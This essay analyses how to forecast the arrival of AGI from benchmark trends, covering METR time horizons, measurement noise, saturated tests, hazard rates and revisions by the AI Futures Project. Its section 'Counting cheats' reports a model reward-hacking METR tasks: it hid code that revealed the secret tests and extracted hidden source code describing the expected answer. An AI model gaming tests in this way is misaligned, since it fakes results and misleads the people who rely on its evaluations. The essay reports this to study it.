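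A confidence interval can also miss errors that many tasks share. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. If those estimates were all twice the true times, a horizon in that range would be too long by roughly one doubling, and AGI would arrive four months later than forecast.

Noise matters much more when a forecaster uses two models to estimate how fast AI is improving. Suppose two models are released a year apart, each with an error as large as Mythos Preview's, and their measured horizons differ by three doublings. If the errors are independent, the true difference could be anywhere from 1.1 to 4.9 doublings, which gives a doubling time of 2.4 to 11 months. The 9.3 doublings in the earlier example could then take less than two years or more than eight. This overstates the uncertainty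 somewhat, because both models attempt the same tasks, so some of the errors cancel, and forecasters usually fit a trend to more than two models. Opus 4.6's estimated horizon was twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, but Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real, and David Rein of METR stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy".

Mistakes in the analysis matter too. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes an error in regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. Fixing it in March 2026 lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, which delays the forecast by five or six weeks. Because earlier models' horizons fell by less, the fix also flattens the trend slightly. If it reduces two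 years of progress from 6 doublings to 5.7, the doubling time rises from 4 months to 4.2, and the 37-month wait in the earlier example becomes about 41 months. That is still a small revision, but it is almost three times the delay from correcting only the starting level.

### Counting cheats

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. METR detected more cheating, meaning the reward hacks its staff check for, than in any public model it had run with the same basic scaffold. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

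The model's 50% horizon depends heavily on what METR does with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | Effect on arrival date, at four months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 11 months earlier |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | At least 18 months earlier |

This choice moves the date more than going from one end of Mythos Preview's confidence interval to the other. More attempts at the same tasks wouldn't settle the choice, because the disagreement is about what the test should measure.

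Counting cheats as successes is hard to defend, since the model didn't do the task. Leaving them out assumes that the model would have done about as well on those tasks as on the others, which is too generous if it cheats mostly when it gets stuck. Counting them as failures assumes that it couldn't have done any of those tasks without cheating, which is probably too harsh.

For a forecast of AC, counting cheating as failure seems the best choice, because a company can't lay off its engineers if their replacement fakes results. But better training might quickly remove the cheating, and the model's measured horizon would then jump without much change in its underlying skill. METR thinks prompt wording can change how often models cheat, so even a small change to the test could produce such a jump.

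A forecaster should treat cheating the same way for every model in the trend. If she excludes runs with cheating for new models but counts them as failures for old ones, she will find an acceleration that didn't happen.

### Where is the ten-minute AGI?

By spring 2025, the best models had time horizons of about an hour on METR's tasks, yet people still wrote their own emails, few of which take that long. Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, used this puzzle to argue that METR's results don't mean AI can do most of what humans can do in an hour, and gave three reasons.

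Time horizons depend on the kind of task. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, people succeeded about 73% of the time on tasks with a median length of 112 seconds, while the best AI systems scored a little over 40%. By contrast, Tamay Besiroglu calculated that the AI systems of the early 1990s would have had a horizon of hours or days if it were measured on chess. His conversion from chess ratings to hours was speculative, but some researchers once considered chess an important step towards AGI. In hindsight, strong chess programs were about as likely to appear if AGI was twenty years away as if it was a hundred years away.

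The time horizon also depends on how reliable a model must be. Extending METR's curve to a 99% success rate cuts the horizon from an hour to less than a minute. Ho acknowledged that METR had too little data to measure such high success rates, and that people fail at long tasks too.

His remaining reason was missing context. When he went through emails he had received, he found that an AI could have written reasonable sentences for them but lacked information about earlier conversations or his preferences. Giving it that information might require recording people's meetings, which raises privacy and security problems. Some of this delay is in adoption, so it matters more for forecasts of economic change than for forecasts of AI capabilities.

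METR's own trials with software developers showed how large the gap can be. In early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

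A follow-up that began in August 2025 had a more favourable result. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, though both estimates are consistent with no effect. METR considers these speedups (1.2x and 1.04x) too low, partly because some developers refused to take part and others held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

The trials can correct a forecaster's estimate of present uplift, but they are hard to turn into a trend. For the returning developers, uplift went from 0.84x to about 1.2x. Uplift minus one started below zero, so it has no doubling time. The selection problem also got worse between the two trials as more developers came to depend on AI.

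*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes giving six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index. This is good evidence that AGI hasn't already arrived, but weaker evidence about how far away it is, because a model just below the standard and one far below it would both fail.

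### Does the rate of improvement carry over?

In the comments on Ho's essay, one reader expected slower improvement on benchmarks that better reflect economic value. Thomas Kwa of METR replied that he expected other kinds of work to be harder for AI by a constant factor, but expected AI performance on them to improve at similar rates.

A lot depends on who is right. If AI's horizon on real work is 50 times shorter but doubles every four months, the forecaster adds 5.6 doublings, or 23 months, to her wait. If the horizon also doubles half as fast, she has to double the whole wait, including those 23 months. (She shouldn't add anything for the lower level if her required horizon already allows for benchmark tasks being easier than real ones.)

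Kwa tested his prediction in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, which used nine existing benchmarks and separate data on Tesla's self-driving software:

| Kind of task | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, maths contests, science questions | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2–6 months |
| Visual computer use | 40–100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla self-driving | Measured by a different method | About 20 months |
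| Questions about videos | Not meaningful: longer videos were hardly any harder | |

Computer use fits his prediction well. It was about two years behind software but improving at about the same rate. Self-driving doesn't fit, because it improved several times more slowly.

The comparison is also rough. For some benchmarks, Kwa had only a model's overall score, so he assumed the slope of the curve and estimated the horizon that would produce that score. His choice of benchmarks may also have favoured his prediction. METR notes that people may build benchmarks in areas where they expect progress soon, and that tests are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes it easy to train models for them.

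Kwa and colleagues also checked how AI does on messier work by rating METR's original tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as irreversible mistakes and unclear feedback. AI did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at about the same rate. However, a computer could grade all of these tasks. In later work, METR found that AI's performance drops substantially when people judge the result as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

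OpenAI's figures for its own research are more relevant to the question. They imply a doubling time of roughly five months at 50% success, which is close to METR's four months and far shorter than the doubling time for self-driving.

Results are much worse at 80% success. Naam estimates the horizon on real work at about 9 minutes for Google's models and 16 minutes for OpenAI's, 41 and 33 times shorter than he would expect from their ECI scores. Each gap equals a little over five doublings, or 20 to 21 months if the horizon doubles every four months. OpenAI's 80% horizon has also grown much more slowly than its 50% horizon, because its agents improved a lot on long tasks they often fail and less on short tasks they usually complete. Whether the 50% or 80% horizon matters more for AC depends on how easily a company can check an agent's work and have it try again.

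Another problem with the OpenAI data is that staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved. OpenAI warned of this, the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The figures understate progress if staff handed over harder tasks, and overstate it if staff learned which tasks agents are good at.

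So Kwa's prediction holds up fairly well for AC, which is about software, at least for tasks where occasional success is useful. It is less useful for forecasting TED-AI, whose arrival depends on the last skills that AI learns. METR points out that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, mostly use skills that none of these benchmarks test. An essential skill that needed 9.3 doublings at the self-driving rate would take more than 15 years.

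### Tests that companies train for

AI companies and forecasters follow the same benchmarks. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes OpenAI and Anthropic competing to beat each other's time horizons. Bengio and colleagues warn that developers sometimes optimize models for benchmarks in ways that don't carry over well to real applications.

Targeted training makes a pass less informative. In the earlier two-world example, a pass had an 80% chance in the fast world and a 20% chance in the slow one, so it raised the fast world's probability from 30% to 63%. Suppose targeted training raises those chances to 90% and 60%. A pass then raises the fast world's probability only to 39%. A miss still lowers it to 10%, because a miss is still four times as likely in the slow world as in the fast one.

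Targeted training can raise a benchmark score without distorting it. If a company trains models on software engineering and they become better software engineers, the higher score reflects a real improvement. A forecaster should discount the score when models improve on the benchmark but not on similar tasks that the company had no reason to train for.

### Saturated and faulty tests

A test that is too easy can't distinguish very good models. The UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network as its hardest hacking test and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12.

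The institute's failed prediction is evidence that hacking ability grew faster than specialists expected. But the test gives little idea how much better GPT-6.2 Astra is than GPT-6 Astra. A model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times out of 12, so the result is compatible with any true rate from roughly 78% to nearly 100%.

Faulty questions can cap scores well below 100%. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, out of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. At least 82 of the 138 (59.4%) had tests that reject correct solutions. Those 82 make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model could solve every problem correctly and score as little as 84%.

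The faulty tests may explain part of the shortfall against *AI 2027*'s prediction for this benchmark, where progress ran at about 0.2 times the predicted pace. Anyone who divided their whole expected wait for AGI by 0.2 would have treated a defect in the benchmark as slow AI progress. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores. The two faults don't cancel in any predictable way, so a small change in score near the ceiling provides almost no evidence about AI progress.

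METR has responded to saturation by adding longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can do tasks on METR's November suite that take a person about a work week, and that time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. A rough check gives a similar rate. The horizon rose from 16 hours for Mythos Preview in April to 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September, and that is 1.3 doublings in five months, or one every 3.8 months. But the check is weak, because the 16-hour figure was only a lower bound and came from a different suite.

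### Better models that nobody outside has tested

Public benchmark results cover the models that companies have released and testers have had time to evaluate. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, notes that when METR investigated Anthropic this autumn, the company had three internal models better than any public one. In August 2026, METR's public page still had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and METR warns readers not to treat the page as a complete list of the most capable models.

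A constant lag is easy to handle. If public models are always six months behind internal ones, the forecaster subtracts six months from her estimate of the time until AGI and keeps her estimate of the rate of progress unchanged.

A changing lag between internal and public models is more misleading than a constant one. Suppose the lag grows from two months to six over a year in which internal models improve exactly as expected. Public models would then show only eight months of progress in twelve, or 0.67 times the expected pace. Applying that factor in full would stretch an eight-year wait for AGI to twelve years, even though internal progress hadn't slowed. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* describes a milder case at Anthropic, where including the newest internal models raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7x to 1.9x.

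### When five benchmarks are worth one and a half

Multiplying the likelihood ratios from several benchmarks is only right if the benchmarks' errors are independent. If they are, five benchmarks that each favour the fast world with a ratio of 2 give a combined ratio of 32, which raises the probability of the fast world from 30% to 93%. But benchmarks that use similar coding tasks, or measure models trained in the same way, will often be wrong in the same direction.

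When errors have the same size and the same correlation $\rho$ with one another, $n$ benchmarks are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.6, five benchmarks are worth about 1.5. The combined likelihood ratio falls from 32 to 2.8, and the fast world ends up at 54%. Even a thousand such benchmarks would be worth fewer than two independent ones.

Nobody has published a good estimate of this correlation for agentic benchmarks, but it seems to be high. Naam's rule that five ECI points go with one doubling of the 80% horizon works only because the two measures rise together. Benjamin Todd also used Anthropic's index to estimate a horizon of 30–40 hours, which was close to the work week that METR later reported. The index is therefore a useful substitute when METR hasn't tested a model. For the same reason, someone who has already updated on a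 longer horizon should update very little on the matching rise in the index.

A measure with different weaknesses adds more evidence. METR has tried one called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which spending on an AI or a human yields the same improvement. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, six models each had up to $10,000 to speed up the training of a small language model whose training volunteers had already made 33 times faster. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 managed about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while a 1% improvement by humans costs roughly $2,500. The estimated horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

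Those results are less impressive than the same companies' time horizons, perhaps because the models had to find ideas that experts had missed. The comparison is rough, since METR based the human cost partly on interviews with only two contributors. A computer can also check the task's outcome, so companies could train models for it. But the task gives partial credit and has no fixed top score, and a model can't do well just by reproducing known solutions. If expenditure horizons began doubling as fast as time horizons, a forecaster would have a good reason to update on both.

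## What should be concluded when time passes without AGI?

If a forecaster gives AGI some chance of arriving this year and it doesn't arrive, she has to move that probability to later years. Her median date then moves later, even if AI has improved exactly as she expected. Whether the remaining wait gets shorter or longer depends on the shape of her distribution.

### The hazard rate

The hazard rate is the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it hasn't arrived before then. If $f(t)$ is the probability density of arrival at time $t$ and $S(t)$ is the chance that AGI still hasn't arrived by then, the hazard is

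$$h(t)=\frac{f(t)}{S(t)}$$

A constant hazard suits a process like radioactive decay, where an old atom is no more likely to decay in the next year than a new one. A rising hazard suits a project with a roughly known amount of work left, since each year of work leaves less to do. A falling hazard suits a problem of unknown difficulty, because each failure is evidence that the problem is hard.

Here are three invented forecasters who all start with a median wait of eight years. The last two columns give the median remaining wait if AGI still hasn't arrived:

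| Hazard | Chance of no AGI after $t$ years | After 4 years | After 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | $2^{-t/8}$ | 8 years | 8 years |
| Rising in proportion to time | $2^{-(t/8)^2}$ | 4.9 years | 3.3 years |
| Falling | $8/(8+t)$ | 12 years | 16 years |

All three median dates move later, but by very different amounts. After eight years without AGI, the forecaster with a rising hazard has moved her date by 3.3 years, and the one with a falling hazard has moved hers by 16 years.

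At any moment, the median date moves later at a rate of

$$\frac{h(\text{now})}{h(\text{median date})}$$

years per year. If the two hazards are equal, the date moves a year later each year and the wait stays the same. If the hazard will be higher at the median date than it is now, the date moves more slowly than the calendar and the wait shrinks.

### The two worlds after five years

In the earlier two-world example, the hazard is constant within each world, so if the forecaster knew which world she was in, her median remaining wait would stay at 4 years in the fast world or 12 years in the slow one. She doesn't know, so each year without AGI gives her some evidence that she is in the slow world. The chance of five years passing without AGI is 42% in the fast world and 75% in the slow one, so after five such years her probability of being in the fast world falls from 30% to 19%.

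Her overall chance of AGI in the next year falls from 8.7% to 7.6%, and her median remaining wait rises from 8.4 years to 9.6, so her median date has moved 6.2 years later over five years. For the same reason, if someone is unsure which of several constant hazards is correct, their overall hazard will fall as time passes without AGI.

### Counting failures since 1956

Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) bases a forecast almost entirely on the fact that AGI hasn't arrived. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since learned only how much effort went into the field each year and that nobody has built AGI. He defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

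He treats each year of research as a trial that might have succeeded. Let $p$ be the chance that the first trial succeeds. After $n$ failures, the chance that the next one succeeds is

$$\frac{1}{1/p+n}$$

If the first-trial probability is 1/50, ten failures lower the probability for the next trial to 1/60. Davidson's central value for the first-trial probability is 1/300. The 64 failures up to the end of 2020 lower the next-trial probability to 1/364, which gives a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036. Under this rule, the median remaining wait is $1/p+n-1$ trials, where $p$ is the first-trial probability and $n$ is the number of failures. Every year without AGI therefore adds a year to the median wait, as in the last row of the table above. With Davidson's central value, the median wait is 369 years by the end of 2026.

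(The formula assumes one "virtual success", Davidson's setting for how firmly the forecaster holds her initial estimate. With half a virtual success, each failure counts twice.)

The choice of $p$ matters most. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for events we know nothing about, sets it at 1/2. That gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036, but implies that researchers starting in 1956 had a 91% chance of building AGI within ten years. Davidson instead looked at how long comparable achievements have taken. Eleven major successes in science and technology took a median of 75 years, and well-known mathematical conjectures have about a 1/170 chance of being solved in any year. He chose a range of 1/1000 to 1/100 for $p$, but considered all the comparisons fairly weak.

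The start date is also debatable. Someone could start counting in 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, or in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work. These are Davidson's chances of AGI by 2036, as seen from 2020:

| First-trial probability | Start in 2000 | 1956 | 1650 | 5000 BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 19% | 12% | 3.7% | 0.23% |
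| 1/300 | 4.8% | 4.2% | 2.3% | 0.22% |

The last column gives a year in the Bronze Age the same weight as a year of modern research. When Davidson instead weighted each year by its technological progress, the period before 1956 shrank to 139 trials and the bottom-right figure rose to 3.1%.

Changing what counts as a trial has a larger effect. His central estimate is 4% if a trial is a calendar year, 8% if it is a 1% increase in total research years so far, and 15% if it is a 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest training run. Research effort and computing power were growing quickly, so the last two definitions give many more trials before 2036. Weighing all the definitions, he arrived at 8%, with a range of 1% to 18%.

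One reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an explainer that Epoch AI published in 2022, rejected the whole approach. The reader argued that AI research had no clear first trial, that we couldn't sensibly assign such a trial a probability, and that we would learn nothing from it about later trials. The basic rule is certainly odd in implying that AGI was more likely in 1957 than in any later year.

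Davidson tested versions in which researchers must solve several problems before AGI arrives. In these versions, the hazard starts very low, rises for decades and slowly falls. If they give the same chance of AGI in the first 100 years as the basic rule, their yearly chances differ from the rule's by less than a factor of about two after 50 years. So the objection matters much less for a forecast made today than for one made in 1957, but the choice of $p$ is still as subjective as before.

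### Why the calendar is weak evidence

Davidson's method deliberately leaves out how close AI is to AGI and how fast it is getting there, though he acknowledges that this may be the most important evidence. With his central first-trial probability, a forecaster using only his formula would have lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of AGI from 1/364 after 2020 to 1/370 after 2026, even though AI time horizons grew from seconds to at least 16 hours over about the same period.

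In the two-world example, a year without AGI has a likelihood ratio of 0.89, which lowers the probability of the fast world from 30% to just under 28%. Missing the benchmark milestone had a ratio of ¼, which lowered it from the same 30% to 10%. Twelve years without AGI would provide as much evidence as the missed milestone.

A year without AGI is weak evidence because most forecasts predict that any single year will pass without it. AGI's absence is much stronger evidence against confident short timelines. Someone who gave AGI a 90% chance of arriving within three years, then saw three years pass without it, should seriously doubt whatever made them so confident. Davidson reaches a similar conclusion about the decades since 1956. The lack of success so far is a reason not to be confident that AGI is imminent, but it can't justify a very low chance of AGI by 2036 unless the forecaster already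 expected AGI to take hundreds of years or more.

A forecaster who extrapolates from the latest time horizon should not count AGI's absence twice. Her calculation starts from what AI can do today, so it already accounts for today's AI not being AGI. If she calculates a wait of 37 months from the current horizon, the fact that last year passed without AGI is no reason to lengthen it.

### Does the yearly chance peak around 2030?

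80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* argues that if AGI doesn't arrive in the next five years, the chance of it arriving in the following five will be lower, because AI progress depends on rapid growth in computing power and research labour that can't continue much beyond 2030. Many people assume instead that the chance will be about the same.

The computing power available for AI is tripling every year. Part of that growth has come from shifting chip-making capacity to AI from other products, mostly mobile phones. AI chips already use about half of the most advanced capacity at TSMC, which makes all the leading AI chips, so once that share doubles, growth will depend on new factories. These need lithography machines that only ASML makes. Even at maximum output, ASML might be able to support only 20% annual growth in world chip production from 2029. If chips also become 30% more efficient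 each year, AI computing power would grow by about 50% a year.

On a log scale, growing 50% a year is 2.7 times slower than tripling every year. If computing power were the only driver of progress, what now takes two years would take more than five. 80,000 Hours estimates three to five years, presumably because better algorithms would still help. But finding them takes researchers, and as discoveries get harder, the workforce has to keep growing to maintain the same rate of progress. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 in 2025, and AI companies can't all keep growing tenfold every four years. If growth in researchers and computing power both slow sharply, two years of progress might take five to seven.

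Davidson's formula gives a similar result if a trial is a 1% increase in computing power. A year contains 110 trials if computing power triples and 41 if it grows by 50%. A slowdown from the first rate to the second therefore reduces the yearly chance of AGI by nearly two-thirds, in addition to the slow decline from repeated failure.

Others agree with parts of this argument. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* expects exponential growth in computing power, investment and data to continue until 2030. The AI Futures Project expects growth to slow later and accounted for this when it adjusted the dates in *AI 2027*. It also told a reader that another year of data should normally make forecasters more certain, but evidence for longer timelines may make them less certain. This is partly because slower growth in computing power and labour spreads the later arrival dates over more years.

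The invented forecaster whose median was spring 2031 has a distribution of this kind. If AGI doesn't arrive and she learns nothing else, her forecast changes like this:

| No AGI by the end of | Chance of AGI in the next year | Median date | Remaining wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | May 2031 | 4.4 years |
| 2027 | 17% | End of 2031 | 4.0 years |
| 2028 | 16% | September 2034 | 5.7 years |
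| 2030 | 15% | August 2038 | 7.7 years |
| 2031 | 6% | February 2040 | 8.1 years |

The wait until her median date starts growing in 2028, well before the yearly chance of AGI drops sharply, because by the end of that year her median has moved past 2031, into the years when the yearly chance is much lower. Three years without AGI from the end of 2027 make her median almost seven years later.

The odds from 80,000 Hours imply a gentler decline. It puts very roughly 40% on AI with transformative effects in the next few years, 30% on a slower path that gets there before 2036, and 30% on everything else. If the first period ends with 2029, the yearly chance is about 16% until then and 11% from 2030 to 2035. These odds are for transformative AI rather than AGI, and they assume no major pause. 80,000 Hours also says they can easily move by 25 percentage points from day to day.

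One reply to the argument for a peak is that money could ease the bottlenecks. TSMC has invested only $150 billion in the last five years, and AI companies with trillions of dollars in revenue could pay for far more chip factories. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could also afford to pay two or three times as much for it.

The other reply is that AI could do the research itself. The number of AI researchers would then grow with computing power, and better algorithms could make up for the slower growth in chips. METR's finding that AI use caused most of the recent speedup at Anthropic supports this reply. If AI's contribution to research keeps growing, the yearly chance of AGI could continue to rise after 2030.

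This is a good reason to expect AGI sooner, but a weaker reason to expect a high hazard in 2032 if AGI hasn't arrived by then. If AI greatly accelerates its own development, AGI will probably arrive before 2032. A forecaster who reaches 2032 without it should think it more likely that the feedback was weak or that something else held progress back. She would need to see research speeding up then to keep her estimate of the yearly chance high.

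### Forecasts that stay the same distance away

A forecaster can coherently give a median of eight years to AGI in both 2026 and 2030, and she should if she assumes a constant hazard. But her chance of AGI by a fixed date must fall. In 2026 she gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2034, and in 2030 she should lower that to 29%. If she still says 50%, she implies a median of four years, which contradicts the eight she gives.

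If a forecaster has assumed a constant hazard and said for twelve years that AGI is "three years away", her first forecast implied only a 6% chance that it would take this long. She should suspect that her hazard was too high and lengthen her estimate of the remaining wait.

It is harder to defend keeping AGI the same number of years away if the forecast comes from a benchmark trend. In the earlier example, AI's time horizon had to double 9.3 more times, which would take 37 months at four months per doubling. If the trend holds for a year, 6.3 doublings remain and the wait should be 25 months. To keep the wait at 37 months, the forecaster has to raise the required horizon eightfold or assume that doublings will now take almost six months. Either change could be right, for example if models with long horizons turned out to be surprisingly bad at real work. If she can't name the evidence for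 the change, she is only adjusting her assumptions to preserve the forecast.

AI company leaders often seem to push back their forecasts, but many of their statements are too vague to test. 80,000 Hours quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as saying in January 2025 that powerful capabilities were two to three years away. A year later he said that, if the exponential continued, AI would be better than humans at essentially everything in no more than "a few years". His first forecast would have left one to two years by then, but the second describes a more demanding target, and "a few" is imprecise. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said "probably 3–5 years away" in January 2025 and "only a few years out" in June 2026, so his date may have moved by more than a year or not at all. Neither man attached a probability to these statements.

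The dates in the argument about slowing growth have not changed so far. In 2025, an earlier version of the 80,000 Hours article, *The case for AGI by 2030*, put the start of the bottlenecks around 2030, and so does the October 2026 version. It would be reasonable to move that date later if chip production grew faster than expected, but not simply because 2030 had arrived.

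## How have forecasters revised their dates since 2025, and were the revisions sound?

The AI Futures Project moved its dates later by years during 2025, then earlier three times in 2026. By November they were at least as early as they had been in April 2025. The project published its reasons each time, so outsiders can check whether the revisions followed from the evidence.

### The dates in order

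AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) gave median dates of 2028, 2030 and 2033 for a superhuman coder, depending on the forecaster. The ranges were very wide, with a 90th percentile of 2040 for the earliest forecast and beyond 2050 for the other two.

By the end of the year, the AI Futures Project had moved its dates later. Kokotajlo said things were going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario" and gave "around 2030" as his new forecast, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. The project's new forecasting model, published that month, also gave later dates.

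These are the medians since then:

| Forecast made | Target | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around January 2026 | AC | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | SAR | Start of 2029 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

The target changes from AC to SAR halfway down the table. SAR is harder to reach, so Kokotajlo's August date isn't a delay. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* described the project's timelines as slightly shorter than before.

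Both April revisions were about as large as the forecasters' stated reasons justified, since those reasons roughly reproduce the new dates. In April, Kokotajlo's old AC date was about 43 months away. Cutting his doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 shortens the wait to 31 months, and his lower required horizon removes another six months, which gives May 2028. Lifland's old date was about 70 months away, and his new doubling time of 4.5 months shortens that to 57 months, or early 2031. The date he published was mid-2030.

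Some of those reasons should have affected the forecasts earlier, though. The AI Futures Project shortened its estimates of doubling times partly because of new models and METR's enlarged task suite, but also because it had analysed existing data more closely and corrected an old mistake.

The project also gave a little weight to AI company researchers who kept saying that automated AI research was coming soon. It argued that if nobody at the companies expected AC by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt that it would arrive by then, so the fact that some do must count as evidence for it. This is conservation of expected evidence again. But those researchers had been saying the same thing in January, so the only new evidence was that they hadn't changed their minds.

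### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On November 5, METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their combined effort at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. The researchers held around 15 interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, staff surveys and internal research documents. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

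METR's finding that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled in speed depends on what you include:

| Basis | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on its own index (AECI) | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5–2.8x) |
| The same, across alternative analysis choices | 1.1–2.9x |
| Models from all developers | 1.4x |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2x; 1.3x or 3x wouldn't surprise it |

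METR gave two possible explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier results may have been understated, in which case the 1.9x figure is probably too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would make 1.9x a better guide to its real progress.

The choice of index could matter too. Todd says in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that he couldn't get a clear explanation of how Anthropic's index differs from Epoch's. His best guess was that Anthropic's has more agentic and coding tasks, while maths has more influence on the top end of Epoch's. He thought agentic coding mattered more for starting a feedback loop, so he would watch Anthropic's index most. That is reasonable for forecasting SAR, but less so for TED-AI, which requires much more than coding.

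METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was causing about 80% of the current speedup, though other factors probably contributed when the speedup began in late 2025. Most of AI's contribution came from researchers using it as an assistant. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, but Anthropic's researchers saw signs that this could change soon.

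The evidence included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the 12x speedup in October's staff polls, which METR gave little weight, was with the best of these models. That speedup was double the one staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

Anthropic redacted key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and defended the redactions, writing that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies accelerate. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) printed his full statement.

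Forecasters therefore have to judge much of the report by how credible METR is. METR had better access than any of them and no financial stake in the result, although one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticized redactions. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreements within METR's team, which are a reason to take METR's wide range of 1.3x to 3x seriously.

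### How a doubled pace became 2027

Five days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that all of the AI Futures Project's forecasters now expected SAR in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Individual forecasters gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. METR's report was the biggest single reason for the update.

They calculated that AI itself was making progress 1.7 times as fast as before. This follows from METR's figures, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7.

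If "about 2030" means the middle of the year, Lifland's SAR median was 43 months away in November. Dividing that wait by the pace of 1.9 gives 23 months, which would have moved his date to autumn 2028, not 2027. The same calculation cuts Kokotajlo's wait from 26 months to 14, or around the end of 2027. Even these dates are too early, because both men already expected some acceleration.

The rest of the revision comes from treating the speedup as a sign of how far AI has advanced. If AI already makes research 1.7 times as fast, it must be doing a lot of the work, and its next improvements should speed up research further. In *AI 2027*, AI has this much effect on progress five months after the date METR's figures imply, so the project concluded that reality was five months ahead of the scenario on this measure.

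In August it had estimated that events were moving at about 75% of the scenario's pace, which put them roughly four months behind. Most of that nine-month swing probably comes from the change of measure. The August estimate was an average over many kinds of prediction, while the November comparison used only AI's effect on the speed of progress. That effect is more relevant to SAR but much harder to observe than revenue or benchmark scores.

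There is a good case for a large revision here. The project lengthened its forecast in December 2025 largely because it expected less speedup before full coding automation. METR then found that this speedup was large, so a forecaster who lengthened her timeline for that reason should reverse most of that change.

Lifland and colleagues also tried several ways of forecasting SAR:

| Method | SAR arrives |
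|---|---|
| Extrapolate AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolate the share of Anthropic's R&D tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolate how much uplift each ECI point adds | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolate staff estimates of their own uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model, if software progress can sustain itself | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7x speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

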